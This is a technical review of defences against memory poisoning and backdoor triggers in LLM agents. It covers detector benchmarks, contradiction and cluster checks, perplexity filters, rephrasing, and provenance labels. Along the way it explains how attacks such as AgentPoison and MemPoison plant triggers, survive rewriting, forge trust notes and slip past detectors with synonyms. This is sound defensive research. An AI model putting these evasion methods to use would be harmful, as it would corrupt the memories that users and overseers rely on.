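In the table, recall is the share of attacks that a configuration flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flagged.

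| Configuration | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positives, NotInject | False positives, Dolly | False positives, memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple text patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
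| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis without its model stage | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis with GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

The full Aegis pipeline reached a recall of 0.832 on indirect injection, with a false positive rate of 3.5% on NotInject. Karunanidhi's abstract pairs the 0.832 with a rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to the pipeline without its model stage, which has a recall of 0.62. Even 3.5% is far below the 42.8% of LLM Guard and ProtectAI's detector, both built on DeBERTa, a small language model that developers often train as a classifier. A detector with a 42.8% rate would reject about two in five harmless memories that use security vocabulary if it screened them before storage.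 LLM Guard and ProtectAI's detector have almost identical scores throughout, so they probably count as one piece of evidence about such detectors rather than two.

Claude Haiku 4.5, used alone as a judge, caught more attacks of both kinds than the Aegis pipeline that uses the same model, with the same false positive rate on NotInject. Adding stages that can only raise more flags should not lower recall, so the pipeline's model stage presumably uses a stricter prompt or threshold than the plain judge, or is not run on every item. The pipeline costs less than the plain judge because most writes can skip the model call.

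Builders can draw only limited conclusions from these figures because Karunanidhi's company, Quantify Labs, makes Aegis, and Karunanidhi chose the competitors and the test collections. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker reworded text after seeing it blocked. Karunanidhi built a test with an adaptive attacker but did not finish it, and so makes no claim about how well the screens would resist one. The published table also omits the false positive rate on deepset's 399 harmless items, which would have been a useful check on the model judges' high recall.

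### What each stage caught

Aegis records which stage flagged an item, so Karunanidhi could switch the stages on one at a time. The last row uses Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Stages in use | Recall, direct | Recall, indirect | False positives, NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and structure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With secrets detector added | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| With instruction rules added | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
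| With model stage added | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The secrets detector accounted for all 155 indirect injections caught before the model stage. The instruction rules, which are meant to find injections, added none. Many InjecAgent attacks try to steal data and contain strings that look like credentials, which the detector flagged. Karunanidhi counts this as a real defensive result but does not call it injection detection.

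That reading seems right, and it means the 62% would not carry over to attacks of a different kind. For example, the secrets detector would miss a command to add a stranger to every calendar invitation, because the command contains no password. On direct injection, Aegis's rules had the same recall and false positive rate as the simple text patterns. Builders who want general protection against indirect injection therefore depend mostly on the model stage, despite the total for the first three stages.

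The secrets detector also makes mistakes on ordinary conversation. When Karunanidhi loaded a benchmark's chat histories into Aegis, the detector rejected 109 of 124,462 exchanges as suspected credential leaks, mostly because people were discussing software settings.

### Plainly worded false statements

Karunanidhi then tested the pipeline on planted text that contains no instructions. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about facts scattered through long chat histories. For 120 of the questions, a language model was given the question and the true answer, and generated a plausible false answer and three short exchanges stating it. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the assistant in the planted exchange confirms that there are 15.

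Aegis rejected none of the resulting 360 entries, which made up about 1.2% of the store. These entries cut the agent's accuracy on the questions from 85% to 30%. The attacker did not tune the wording against the screen or the retriever, except by reusing key words from the question.

Karunanidhi labelled all of these entries as coming from an untrusted channel, which is one of the conditions for calling the model, so the result does not depend on the model stage having skipped them. However, the 0 of 360 and the 0.832 are not quite the same measure. The first counts refusals, while the screening benchmark counts a flag as a catch, and Aegis can flag an entry and still store it. The 360 entries also came from one generator following one recipe, so they are closer to one kind of attack repeated many times than to 360 separate tests.

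### Whether text alone can show a falsehood

Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not have changed the result, because nothing in the wording of a false memory distinguishes it from a true one. Suppose two users each save the sentence "I have 15 playlists", and it is true for only one of them. A screen that checks only the sentence must either block both memories or allow both. Its recall on false statements of this kind therefore can't exceed its false positive rate on identical true ones.

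This holds for facts about a particular user or company, but less so for public facts, because a language model acting as judge can use knowledge from its training to recognise a false claim about, say, the capital of France. It also holds less when the planted text has to steer the agent towards an unusual action. Dash and colleagues' planted advice about re-entering passwords at an outside address contains no command to the model, but a judge can still flag it as suspicious. This may be why the best filter in their tests caught some of the weak-signal attacks, while Aegis caught none of the false playlist counts and similar entries.

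In the LongMemEval test, a screen could have looked up the true answer, because the genuine conversation was in the store before the attacker's entries arrived. Karunanidhi therefore goes too far in arguing that a screen would already have to know the answer to spot such a falsehood, and so would not need the memory. The 0 of 360 result shows the limit of screens that read each new entry in isolation, but not what a screen could do with access to information outside the entry.

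### Outside checks

Some facts can be checked against an authoritative list. For example, a program can check whether a booking service is official by looking up its name in the company's register of approved suppliers, without judging how the text is worded. The attacker must not be able to edit the register. The shared travel-policy folder in the booking assistant's inventory would not qualify, since any member of staff with edit rights could add a supplier to it. Most memories also concern things that no register covers, such as a user's habits and plans.

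A second source can help verify public claims if it is independent of the first. Two web pages that agree may have the same author, and an attacker who can publish one page can usually publish several. A builder should therefore count sources by who controls them and treat repeated statements from one channel as a single source.

Claims about the agent's own past work are easier to check, because the agent's tools can keep a log. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes verifying memories against what happened, and it argues persuasively against two common alternatives. A check for unusual entries fails if the attacker makes the forgery look ordinary, and a cryptographic signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry. An attacker who takes over a plugin with write permission can therefore store false entries with valid signatures. A log of executed steps would expose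 a made-up record of a successful task, but it could not show whether a supplier's new address is genuine.

Even a screen that perfectly judged whether each record was true would miss some attacks, because they involve no false records. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,016 cases about how agents turn experiences into lasting memory. In one group of cases, all the experiences are genuine and the attack changes only which ones the agent keeps, while in another the agent keeps the same experiences but processes them in a different order. Both kinds of attack could push agents running on six recent language models towards the wrong action. They also tested defences against these and more conventional attacks, and report that protection was incomplete and varied with the kind of attack.

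### Forcepoint's risk score

The remaining outside check compares a new entry with what the store already holds. Faizan's post for Forcepoint proposes one as part of a risk score for memories. Each candidate memory gets a record of its source, its creation date and whether the user has confirmed it, and then collects points:

- Wording meant to influence later sessions, such as "from now on", adds 30.
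- A domain, contact or vendor that the organisation has not met before adds 30.
- A contradiction with an existing memory adds 40, and the system holds the new entry until the user confirms it.
- A sensitive subject, such as payment details or vendor information, adds 20.

The reputation of the source also counts, but Faizan gives no points for it. If a memory's score is high, the system rejects it, quarantines it, asks the user or marks it as untrusted.

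A web page might state in visible text that ABC Travel Support is the company's official booking provider, when the agent's memory names the corporate travel portal. A filter for instructions might let the page through because it uses no phrase like "from now on". The page would still score 90, with 30 for the new vendor, 40 for the contradiction and 20 for the subject. This is an advantage over screening the text alone. But if the company has changed its provider, an honest notice would also score 90. The system cannot tell the two apart and leaves the decision to the user, who may not know which provider is correct.

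Nobody appears to have measured how well the scheme works. Faizan publishes no detection rate or false positive rate, and the accompanying program does not implement the proposal. It has no contradiction check, assigns points by different rules, and stores every memory before scoring any of them. Its scoring is also crude. The program gives a memory 25 points if the user has not confirmed it and another 25 if it contains the word "booking", and it blocks anything that reaches 50. A travel assistant using these rules would block many of its memories.

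The proposal also leaves open which existing memories should serve as the reference. If an attacker's entry is the first to name a booking provider, it contradicts nothing, and the later, correct entry is flagged instead. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) makes the related point that scoring makes an attack harder but does not change what the agent treats as true once an entry gets through.

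### A contradiction check with results

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents*, did measure a check of this type. Their MemPoison is a benchmark of 1,227 cases and has no connection with Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. The check compares each new entry x with each trusted memory m and computes a risk:

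r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45 a + 0.35 s + 0.20 u)

Here, a measures how many words the entry and a trusted memory share, s indicates a mismatch in a structured detail such as a domain or email address, and u indicates wording that signals a change, such as "replace" or "switch". The check calculates the risk against each trusted memory and rejects the entry if the highest risk exceeds 0.58.

Suppose a trusted memory gives the travel portal's web address, and a new entry repeats most of the sentence with a different address. With a = 0.8, s = 1 and u = 0, the risk is 0.36 + 0.35 = 0.71, and the check rejects the entry. The false playlist count contains no address and no wording that signals a change, so if plain numbers do not count as structured details, its risk cannot exceed 0.45 however closely it matches the true memory. The formula detects one suspicious kind of edit rather than contradictions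 in general, so it would probably have let most of Karunanidhi's false statements through.

Gao and colleagues tested this and other defences with ten language models, measuring how often the agent's later response matched the attacker's target. The cases fall into three groups: a single entry that is harmful as written, a claim split across several entries that each look harmless, and an entry that takes effect only under a later condition, as a backdoor does.

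| Defence at storage | Single entry | Split claim | Conditional entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Contradiction check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Model judge (Qwen3-8B) | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Erase suspicious phrases, then recheck | 10.8% | 30.5% | 36.1% | 27.7% |

The contradiction check was the best of these against single entries. It did less well against the other two groups, where the new text often has nothing in the store to contradict. For example, a standing order to copy the monthly report to an outside address contradicts nothing if the store has no rule about who receives the report. The model judge was better on such conditional entries, presumably because it examines the order itself, so the two checks complement each other.

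Without an attack, the agent's accuracy was 93.7% with the contradiction check and 94.4% with no defence. This is weak evidence that the check is harmless in ordinary use, because the check admits the clean background memories without examining them. The calibration target for defences with an adjustable threshold is more informative. Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of clean memories, accepting the loss of about 15%. In a separate test, a control that refused every update held the attacker's success rate to 3.7%, but the agent then answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a legitimate update.

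### Telling a change from an attack

Contradiction is a poor sign of attack in a memory that is meant to change. If a user moves to a new city, the true new address conflicts with the stored one just as a planted false address would. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent should save genuine changes but keep out attacks. No fixed rule about what to store can therefore handle both.

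They trained small language models to make this decision, using examples made by inserting genuine changes and attacks into a single conversation. The model receives the new text and up to a set number of related memories, each labeled with its source and date. When it accepts a change, it keeps the old memory and marks it as valid only until the date of the change. Keeping the old memory is worth copying even in a system without a trained model, because it lets a builder undo a mistaken update.

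Zhao and colleagues scored an answer as correct only if the memories behind it were also up to date and free of attacks. Training more than doubled the overall score for each of three models, but they describe the resulting robustness as incomplete. Their poisoning test had only 47 questions under attack, and the attacks did not adapt to the trained model.

The method works partly because, in this set-up, a genuine change comes from the person it concerns, while the attacker controls only text that the user did not write, such as web pages and tool results. It therefore offers little help with the pre-filled prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which reach the assistant as if the user had typed them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds a second chance to catch such entries by checking memories again for contradictions with trusted information when the agent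 retrieves them.

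## Disguised triggers and the checks they pass

A trigger has to appear in both the stored entry and the request that activates it, so a builder can look for it in both places without judging whether the entry is true. Some checks look for odd wording or odd patterns in the embeddings, and others change the request so that a trigger no longer matches.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, it is

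PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The filter, which usually runs a small model such as GPT-2, rejects any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Suppose that every token in a ten-token request has a probability of 0.1, and that adding a trigger doesn't change those probabilities.

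| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain request, 10 tokens | 10.0 |
| With two nonsense tokens (probability 0.0001 each) | 31.6 |
| With two fluent tokens (probability 0.05 each) | 11.2 |
| 100-token request with two nonsense tokens | 11.5 |

A perplexity threshold of 20 catches the nonsense trigger in the short request but not the fluent one. It also misses the nonsense trigger in the long request, because the average includes many normal tokens. A builder can catch that trigger by scoring short stretches of text separately, since a ten-token stretch containing both nonsense tokens has a perplexity of about 40, well above the threshold. This doesn't help much against a fluent trigger, however the stretches are chosen.

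AgentPoison selects its trigger partly for fluency, and Chen and colleagues measured how this affects perplexity. Triggered requests to the driving agent averaged 14.8 with the fluency requirement and 36.6 without it. For question answering the change was small, from 76.6 to 81.8. Triggered requests to the health-records agent averaged 505 even with the requirement, so a builder can't copy a perplexity threshold from one agent to another.

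### What rephrasing did to AgentPoison

An agent can have a language model reword every request before retrieval, rather than reject suspicious ones, in the hope of removing any trigger. Chen and colleagues tested this defense and a perplexity filter against AgentPoison, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an older method that produces strings of unrelated tokens, and BadChain, which uses a phrase written by a language model.

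The table gives end-to-end success. Chen and colleagues don't say which language model and retriever they used for the defended figures, so the undefended column gives the range over all four combinations they tested.

| Attack and agent | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, driving | 54.7–59.6% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| BadChain, driving | 38.4–50.3% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
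| GCG, driving | 37.3–42.5% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| AgentPoison, question answering | 58.6–72.5% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| BadChain, question answering | 44.4–62.4% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| GCG, question answering | 37.3–64.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

Both defences worked well against GCG on the driving agent. Against AgentPoison on the same agent, the perplexity filter lowered success by between 7 and 13 points, and rephrasing by between 4 and 10. These figures don't establish a reduction for question answering, because the defended rates fall inside the undefended range. Retrieval success under rephrasing was also 94.4%, well above the 58% to 67% without a defence, so the two tests must have differed in some way besides the rephrasing.

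Rephrasing made AgentPoison much less effective against the health-records agent. The attack's end-to-end success rate fell from at least 53.7% without a defence to 17.0%, and its retrieval success rate fell from at least 96.7% to 34.0%. The agent still handled 75.1% of ordinary requests correctly, about the same as the better undefended agents. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that AgentPoison is resilient to both defences is therefore too strong. Their main results leave out this agent, and its figures appear in the appendix.

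A second experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests why. When GPT-3.5 reworded only the trigger and preserved its meaning, retrieval success on the health-records agent stayed at 85.1%. A trigger that depends on meaning can keep a similar embedding when its words change, but a model rewording a whole request can leave out a phrase unrelated to the question. The health-records trigger was probably easier to drop because it had only two tokens, compared with six for the driving trigger.

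The builder's instruction to the rewriting model affects whether a trigger survives. An instruction to "keep every detail" also preserves the trigger. Asking the model to "state only what the user needs done" is more likely to remove it, but may also remove a condition the user cared about, such as a spending limit.

### Small random changes

Chen and colleagues also randomly changed the trigger in the request but left the planted entries unchanged. They again don't name the set-up, so the first row below uses GPT-3.5 with one type of retriever, the combination from their other detailed tests.

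| Change to the trigger | Driving, retrieval | Driving, end to end | Health records, retrieval | Health records, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 56.8% | 98.9% | 58.3% |
| Three random letters added | 46.9% | 45.0% | 90.3% | 53.8% |
| One word added | 78.4% | 52.5% | 93.0% | 57.2% |
| Reworded | 66.0% | 49.7% | 85.1% | 50.0% |

Random letters did the most damage on the driving agent. An extra word leaves the other tokens intact, but Chen and colleagues explain that a few letters can change more than three tokens, which can completely change how the encoder represents the phrase.

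The paper doesn't explain why the health-records agent was hardly affected. Its store is much smaller than the driving agent's, so a damaged trigger may still leave the request closer to the planted entries than to anything else. The driving agent also uses an encoder trained on its own number-heavy data, which may handle misspelt English less well.

On the driving agent, the attack's retrieval success fell from 80.0% to 46.9%, but this drop overstates the protection. End-to-end success fell by only 12 points, partly because planted entries can still mislead the model when they make up only some of the retrieved entries.

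A real defence would do worse than this experiment, because the builder doesn't know which words are the trigger. Suppose a 40-word request contains a six-word trigger, and the agent adds three letters, each to a word chosen at random. The chance that this alters the trigger is 1 − (34/40)³, or about 39%. With five separately altered copies of the request, the chance that at least one has an altered trigger is about 91%, but this requires five extra retrievals.

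The agent can then compare what each copy retrieves with what the original retrieved. If one copy retrieves completely different entries, a small part of the request was controlling the search. This also happens with honest requests when the altered word is a customer's name or an invoice number, so a mismatch is better treated as a reason for review than as proof of an attack.

### A trigger that looks like a name

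Wang and colleagues tested similar defences against AgentPoison and their own MemPoison attack, and got very different results for AgentPoison. They applied the perplexity filter to each new memory before storage, whereas Chen and colleagues had applied it to requests.

| Highest perplexity allowed | AgentPoison success | MemPoison success | Accuracy on ordinary questions (MemPoison test) |
|---|---|---|---|
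| 75 | 0% | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 66% | 78% |
| 150 | 17% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | 39% | 88% | 86% |

AgentPoison failed completely at the two stricter thresholds. In Wang and colleagues' version, the stored text joins the trigger to unrelated content, which raises the text's perplexity even if each part is fluent. A builder with a perplexity filter should therefore run it on stored text as well as on requests. However, lowering the threshold from 200 to 75 reduced accuracy by 15 points, because the filter also discarded legitimate memories with unusual wording, and MemPoison still succeeded on 40% of triggered questions.

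Wang and colleagues then tested paraphrasing with four language models. They reworded both the new memories and the later requests, so a trigger had to still match after two separate rewrites. AgentPoison's success rate fell to 0% with all four models. MINJA, the attack in which an ordinary user plants false reasoning, succeeded 27% to 30% of the time, and MemPoison succeeded 77% to 89% of the time.

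MemPoison's trigger survives rewriting because it resembles the name of a person, place or organisation. A model that rewrites text faithfully keeps names, since changing a name changes the meaning. The attack also puts the trigger and the harmful content into one connected statement, so a memory system that extracts separate facts is likely to store them together. Removing names during rewriting would stop the attack, but the agent could no longer look up a customer or a supplier.

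The best defensive result against MemPoison came from the model that selects what to store. Wang and colleagues attacked the HERMES agent, which uses the same model to answer questions and write its memory. The planted text was a harmful medical recommendation presented as the user's preference. Of the seven models tested, the attack succeeded 84% to 100% of the time with five, 71% with GPT-5.4, and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6.

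In an earlier test, a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions. The attack succeeded 88% of the time. The same model thus resisted the planted text when deciding whether to save it, but mostly followed it once it was in memory. This supports using a cautious model for memory writes, even if a cheaper one answers the questions. But the HERMES test involved openly harmful medical advice, and a model may be less likely to reject a false bank detail.

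The choice of encoder also matters. MemPoison transferred well between most of the eight encoders that Wang and colleagues tried, but less well to aMPNet. The attack tended to work better on encoders that give even random pairs of texts a high similarity. A builder can measure this baseline similarity in an afternoon by embedding a few thousand random pairs from the store. With eight encoders, the trend is only suggestive, so it would be rash to choose an encoder on this basis alone.

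Wang and colleagues suggest that the attack may also transfer less well to retrievers that mix embeddings with keyword search, but they did not test this. It could instead transfer better, because standard keyword search gives extra weight to rare words that a request and an entry share, such as a made-up name.

### Looking for clusters of embeddings

Fluent wording does not hide the pattern that a trigger creates among embeddings. MemPoison creates the same kind of tight, distant group as AgentPoison. Wang and colleagues added the trigger to each of 2,000 ordinary memories and found that the altered versions formed a compact group apart from the originals. However, MemPoison normally plants only one memory, so a detector would have no cluster to find.

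Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, built a cluster check for retrieved documents. It works as follows:

1. Retrieve ten documents where the system would normally use five, so that more legitimate ones are present for comparison.
2. Drop near-duplicates, meaning documents with a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more to a higher-ranked one.
3. Group the rest by distance, with a cut-off that depends on how closely packed this particular set of results is.
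4. Score each group of three or more documents, and remove the group with the highest score.

The score is

S = r · log(n + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here r is the similarity between the request and the group's centre, n is the number of documents, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Five planted documents with r = 0.8 and σ = 0.15 score about 9.6 (using natural logarithms). Three legitimate documents with r = 0.7 and σ = 0.4 score about 2.4, so the check removes the planted group.

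Jiao and colleagues tested the check against three attacks without triggers, on three question sets, with five planted documents per question. Attack success, averaged over six language models, ranged from 0.8% to 16.2%. In 896 of the 900 sets of results they examined, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the legitimate ones.

The minimum group size leaves an obvious gap. A check that ignores groups smaller than three would leave in place both the two entries AgentPoison planted against the health-records agent and MemPoison's single memory. The minimum protects honest results, because two documents on the same subject often resemble each other.

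The check wrongly removed up to 10% of the legitimate documents retrieved, but that figure comes from tests under attack, when the planted group usually has the highest score. It may not hold without an attack, because any group the check then removes must be legitimate. A cap on the cut-off makes such removals less common, and Jiao and colleagues report that answers stay accurate on clean results. A company with three similar versions of its travel policy should still test the check on its own documents.

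### Cluster checks against an informed attacker

Researchers have tested such checks against attackers who know about them, though mostly on attacks without triggers. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) presents RAGDefender, another clustering defence, and tests it against synonyms, paraphrases and several separate groups of planted passages, each with a different false answer. When the attacker tried to manipulate the distances between embeddings, attack success was 5% in RAGDefender's best case, compared with 76% and 42% for two earlier defences.

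A different approach is to examine each entry before storage, which works even when the attacker plants only one. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, relies on the closeness to the victim's request that a planted entry needs for retrieval. The check compares each new entry with a record of recent requests and computes

s = ½ (highest similarity) + ½ (average similarity)

It rejects the entry if s is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average for known harmless entries. Gowda proves that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who gradually moves an entry's embedding to make detection less likely also lowers the entry's retrieval rank.

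The proof has two important gaps. First, attackers choose words, and replacing a word moves the embedding in a jump. Gowda found that using synonyms got planted entries past the check with almost no loss of retrieval success. Second, the guarantee assumes that the victim's request is typical of past requests, but an AgentPoison trigger is designed to make it unusual. In the example at the start of this reference, planted entry 1 has a similarity of only 0.28 to the plain request, lower than any legitimate entry. A detector that has only plain requests to compare against would rate it less suspicious than the real payment record.

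Gowda reports that combinations of defences caught every planted entry across three attacks, including AgentPoison, without flagging any harmless entries. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't extend to the synonym attack, and perfect scores in controlled tests rarely hold up in real data stores.

The opposite approach is to look for entries that ordinary requests never retrieve. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) describes a filter that runs many sample queries and removes documents that only a narrow range of them retrieves. This should work well against AgentPoison, since normal requests should almost never retrieve its entries. But the filter would also remove the instructions for replacing a lost passport, which an employee may need once in five years, so it is more sensible to review such documents than to delete them.

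An attacker can also plant many similar entries so that they become the norm a detector compares everything else with, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* points out. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that use retrieval, still treats detecting optimised triggers in embedding space as a research direction rather than a finished defence, which seems fair.

### Dormant memories and everyday topics

Some planted memories need no special phrase. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a document makes an assistant store a false memory about its user, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain outside address. This memory has no effect until the user asks for an export, so the topic acts as the trigger.

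They tested six recent models in later sessions, when the original document was gone. Half of the requests were about the memory's subject. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

| | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Memory retrieved, conversation | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Memory affected the reply once retrieved, conversation | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Memory retrieved, agent tasks | 94–98% | 13–18% |
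| Memory affected the action once retrieved, agent tasks | 60–89% | 6–17% |

Counting the storage step, the attack succeeded on 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests in conversation and at most 1% of unrelated ones. In agent tasks, it succeeded on 3.0% to 66.0% of related requests and 0% to 5% of unrelated ones. Models differed most in whether they stored the memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only about 6% of the memories meant to affect actions, but when it was later given such memories on related tasks, it followed 60% of them.

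None of the checks on requests can detect this trigger, because the request is an ordinary one. Its language is normal, so a perplexity filter won't flag it. Rephrasing "export this report" still leaves a request to export a report, and random letter changes have no unusual string to disrupt. A cluster check won't help with a single planted memory either, because it looks for passages that closely resemble each other. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* argues that this check would catch Phantom, which uses everyday words as triggers, because Phantom's planted passages are that similar.

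The stored memory is also plain, but the document that delivers it is not, because it has to persuade the assistant to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' activations as the models read documents. The best ones scored above 0.95 on AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random poisoned document above a random clean one. Running these classifiers requires access to the model's internals, which builders who use a commercial API don't have. A separate model that scanned documents for the planted passage also did well.

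An attacker who uses an everyday topic as the trigger risks having normal testing set it off. A builder can list the consequential actions an agent can take, write several plain requests for each, and run them regularly against the live store and a clean copy. If the agent adds an outside address to an export only when using the live store, the cause is probably in the memory. This test works only for actions the builder listed, and only if the request is close enough to the attacker's topic.

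### Testing a check fairly

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacker didn't know about it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested system-prompt warnings that an automated optimiser had refined to resist memory attacks. With the original attack, 6.2% of false memories aimed at conversation got into Kimi-K2.6's memory, compared with 64.6% when the attack could adapt to the defended prompt. The rate rose from 1.2% to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and stayed at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

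Adaptive attacks can also be weak. Against a simpler warning, the adapted attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the original. An attacker who knows the defence could still use the original, so the search had failed to find a better attack. A tester should run both attacks and report the higher success rate for each model.

The adaptive attacker should know the check, its threshold and the encoder, and should be free to choose how many entries to plant, which matters for cluster checks. The retrieval measure in Jiao and colleagues' adaptive tests counts only cases in which at least three planted documents reach the top ten, so it does not capture how often only one or two do.

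The test requests must also contain the trigger. Gowda found that earlier attempts to reproduce AgentPoison had used plain requests. At least one planted entry then appeared in the results 25% of the time, compared with 100% when the trigger was present. A defence tested on plain requests would therefore get credit for stopping an attack that hadn't been triggered. To isolate the defence's effect, the test without it should use the same model, retriever and store as the test with it. The published AgentPoison figures don't make clear whether this was done.

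A check tuned on one type of trigger may fail on another. A builder can set the threshold using all but one of the types below, test on the type left out, and repeat this for each type. The right-hand column lists legitimate requests that resemble each type.

| Trigger type | Honest requests to include |
|---|---|
| Unrelated tokens | Part numbers, error codes, pasted program output |
| Fluent but out-of-place phrase | Dictated requests, asides, mixed subjects |
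| Invented name | New customers, foreign names, rare medicines |
| Everyday topic | Normal requests about that topic |
| Trigger inside a document or email | Long quoted threads, signatures, translated text |

The number of attempts limits what a test can show. If a check stops all 100 attacks in a test, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the check must face about 300 varied attacks and stop all of them.

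Evaluations should report the false positive rate separately for unusual honest requests, because an overall average can hide a serious problem. If 2% of honest requests are unusual and a perplexity filter blocks half of those and no others, the overall false positive rate is only 1%. But the blocked requests may all come from the same few people, such as a clerk who pastes part numbers or an employee writing in a second language.

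## Recording where each entry came from and limiting what it can authorise

A builder can also judge an entry by where it came from. This doesn't require spotting a false statement or a disguised trigger, because plausible wording doesn't change the fact that an email came from a stranger. The agent can still read an untrusted entry and mention it in an answer, but it can't pay an invoice based on that entry alone. Dash and colleagues report that current agent systems have no robust way to track the provenance of stored entries, so most builders will have to add one.

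### What to record

Suppose an invoice-handling agent reads an email stating that a supplier has a new bank account, and saves the claim as a memory. A useful record would hold these fields.

| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Email inbox | Determines the origin label |
| Authenticated source | The sender's domain, if the mail server verified it | Identifies the account or system that supplied the text |
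| Time | When the agent saved the memory | Places the entry before or after a known incident |
| Content hash | Fingerprint of the saved text | Reveals later changes |
| Source hash | Fingerprint of the original email | Lets a reviewer match the memory to the email |
| Parent entries | The email, and any memories the agent had retrieved | Carries restrictions over to derived text |
| Scope | One user's payment tasks | Limits who can retrieve the entry, and for what |
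| Origin label | Untrusted external | Limits the actions the entry can support |

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that stores most of these fields, along with a hash of everything in the model's context when the entry was written. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses a shorter record, with the entry's content, origin, scope and time, and the class of action it can support.

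The language model can write the content of an entry, but the storage program should set every other field. The program should identify an entry's parents from its own log of what the agent retrieved, since the model may leave some out. In Karunanidhi's memory system, Aegis, a component that writes an entry can give it a lower trust level than the component's own, but never a higher one. If a field is missing, the program should treat the entry as untrusted.

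A retriever can also rank entries by the labels in this record, and a builder can follow the parent links to find everything derived from a bad entry.

### Why the label must come from the channel

An attacker who writes a planted entry can also control any label based on its wording. In some of Louck's tests, the planted text contained forged notes such as "Finance-verified". When a language model judged whether each memory was malicious, 12.9% of these attacks still succeeded. The forged notes could not affect labels that the storage program set from the channel each entry arrived through.

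Asking the agent's own model to record sources is no better because, as Dash and colleagues note, models can't reliably tell sources apart. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models write memories that described their sources, but did not enforce any rule based on those descriptions. Attacks succeeded 97% and 100% of the time in the two synthetic tests. They also asked a model to judge from a memory's text whether it had enough authority. A strict version of this check blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

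The channels need to be narrow enough to separate different authors. Microsoft's researchers found prompts behind other companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons, and a single "chat" channel would label those prompts as the user's own words. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting agent memory, treats typed text as trusted and pasted text as untrusted. Text filled in by a link should also be labelled untrusted. In a store that several users share, "user" should mean the person making the current request. Otherwise the false reasoning that an ordinary user plants in the MINJA attack would have full authority over everyone's tasks.

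As Karunanidhi stresses, the label doesn't show whether an entry is true. The email about the new bank account may be genuine, and a user may mistype an account number.

### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns a text into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. Changing even one digit of an account number produces a different hash, so comparing an entry's current hash with the stored one reveals whether anyone has altered the entry. This works only if the attacker can't also replace the stored hash. A digital signature adds proof of who wrote the entry, because only the holder of a private key can produce it. A hash chain, in which each log record includes the hash of the previous one, also reveals deletions and changes of order.

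These tools would help against the attack on Claude Code in which an installed package overwrote the agent's memory files, because the agent could refuse to load any file without a valid signature. But the package's script ran under the user's account, so it could sign its own forgeries if that account could read the signing key. The key has to be stored where ordinary programs can't read it.

A signature can't show that the agent was right to save something. Ouyang and Hou tested signatures alone in a simulation of three attacks. The signatures stopped planted entries from an unregistered writer. They didn't stop false records of past work that the agent had saved under its own key, or a harmful summary that the agent had written from an outside document, because both had valid signatures.

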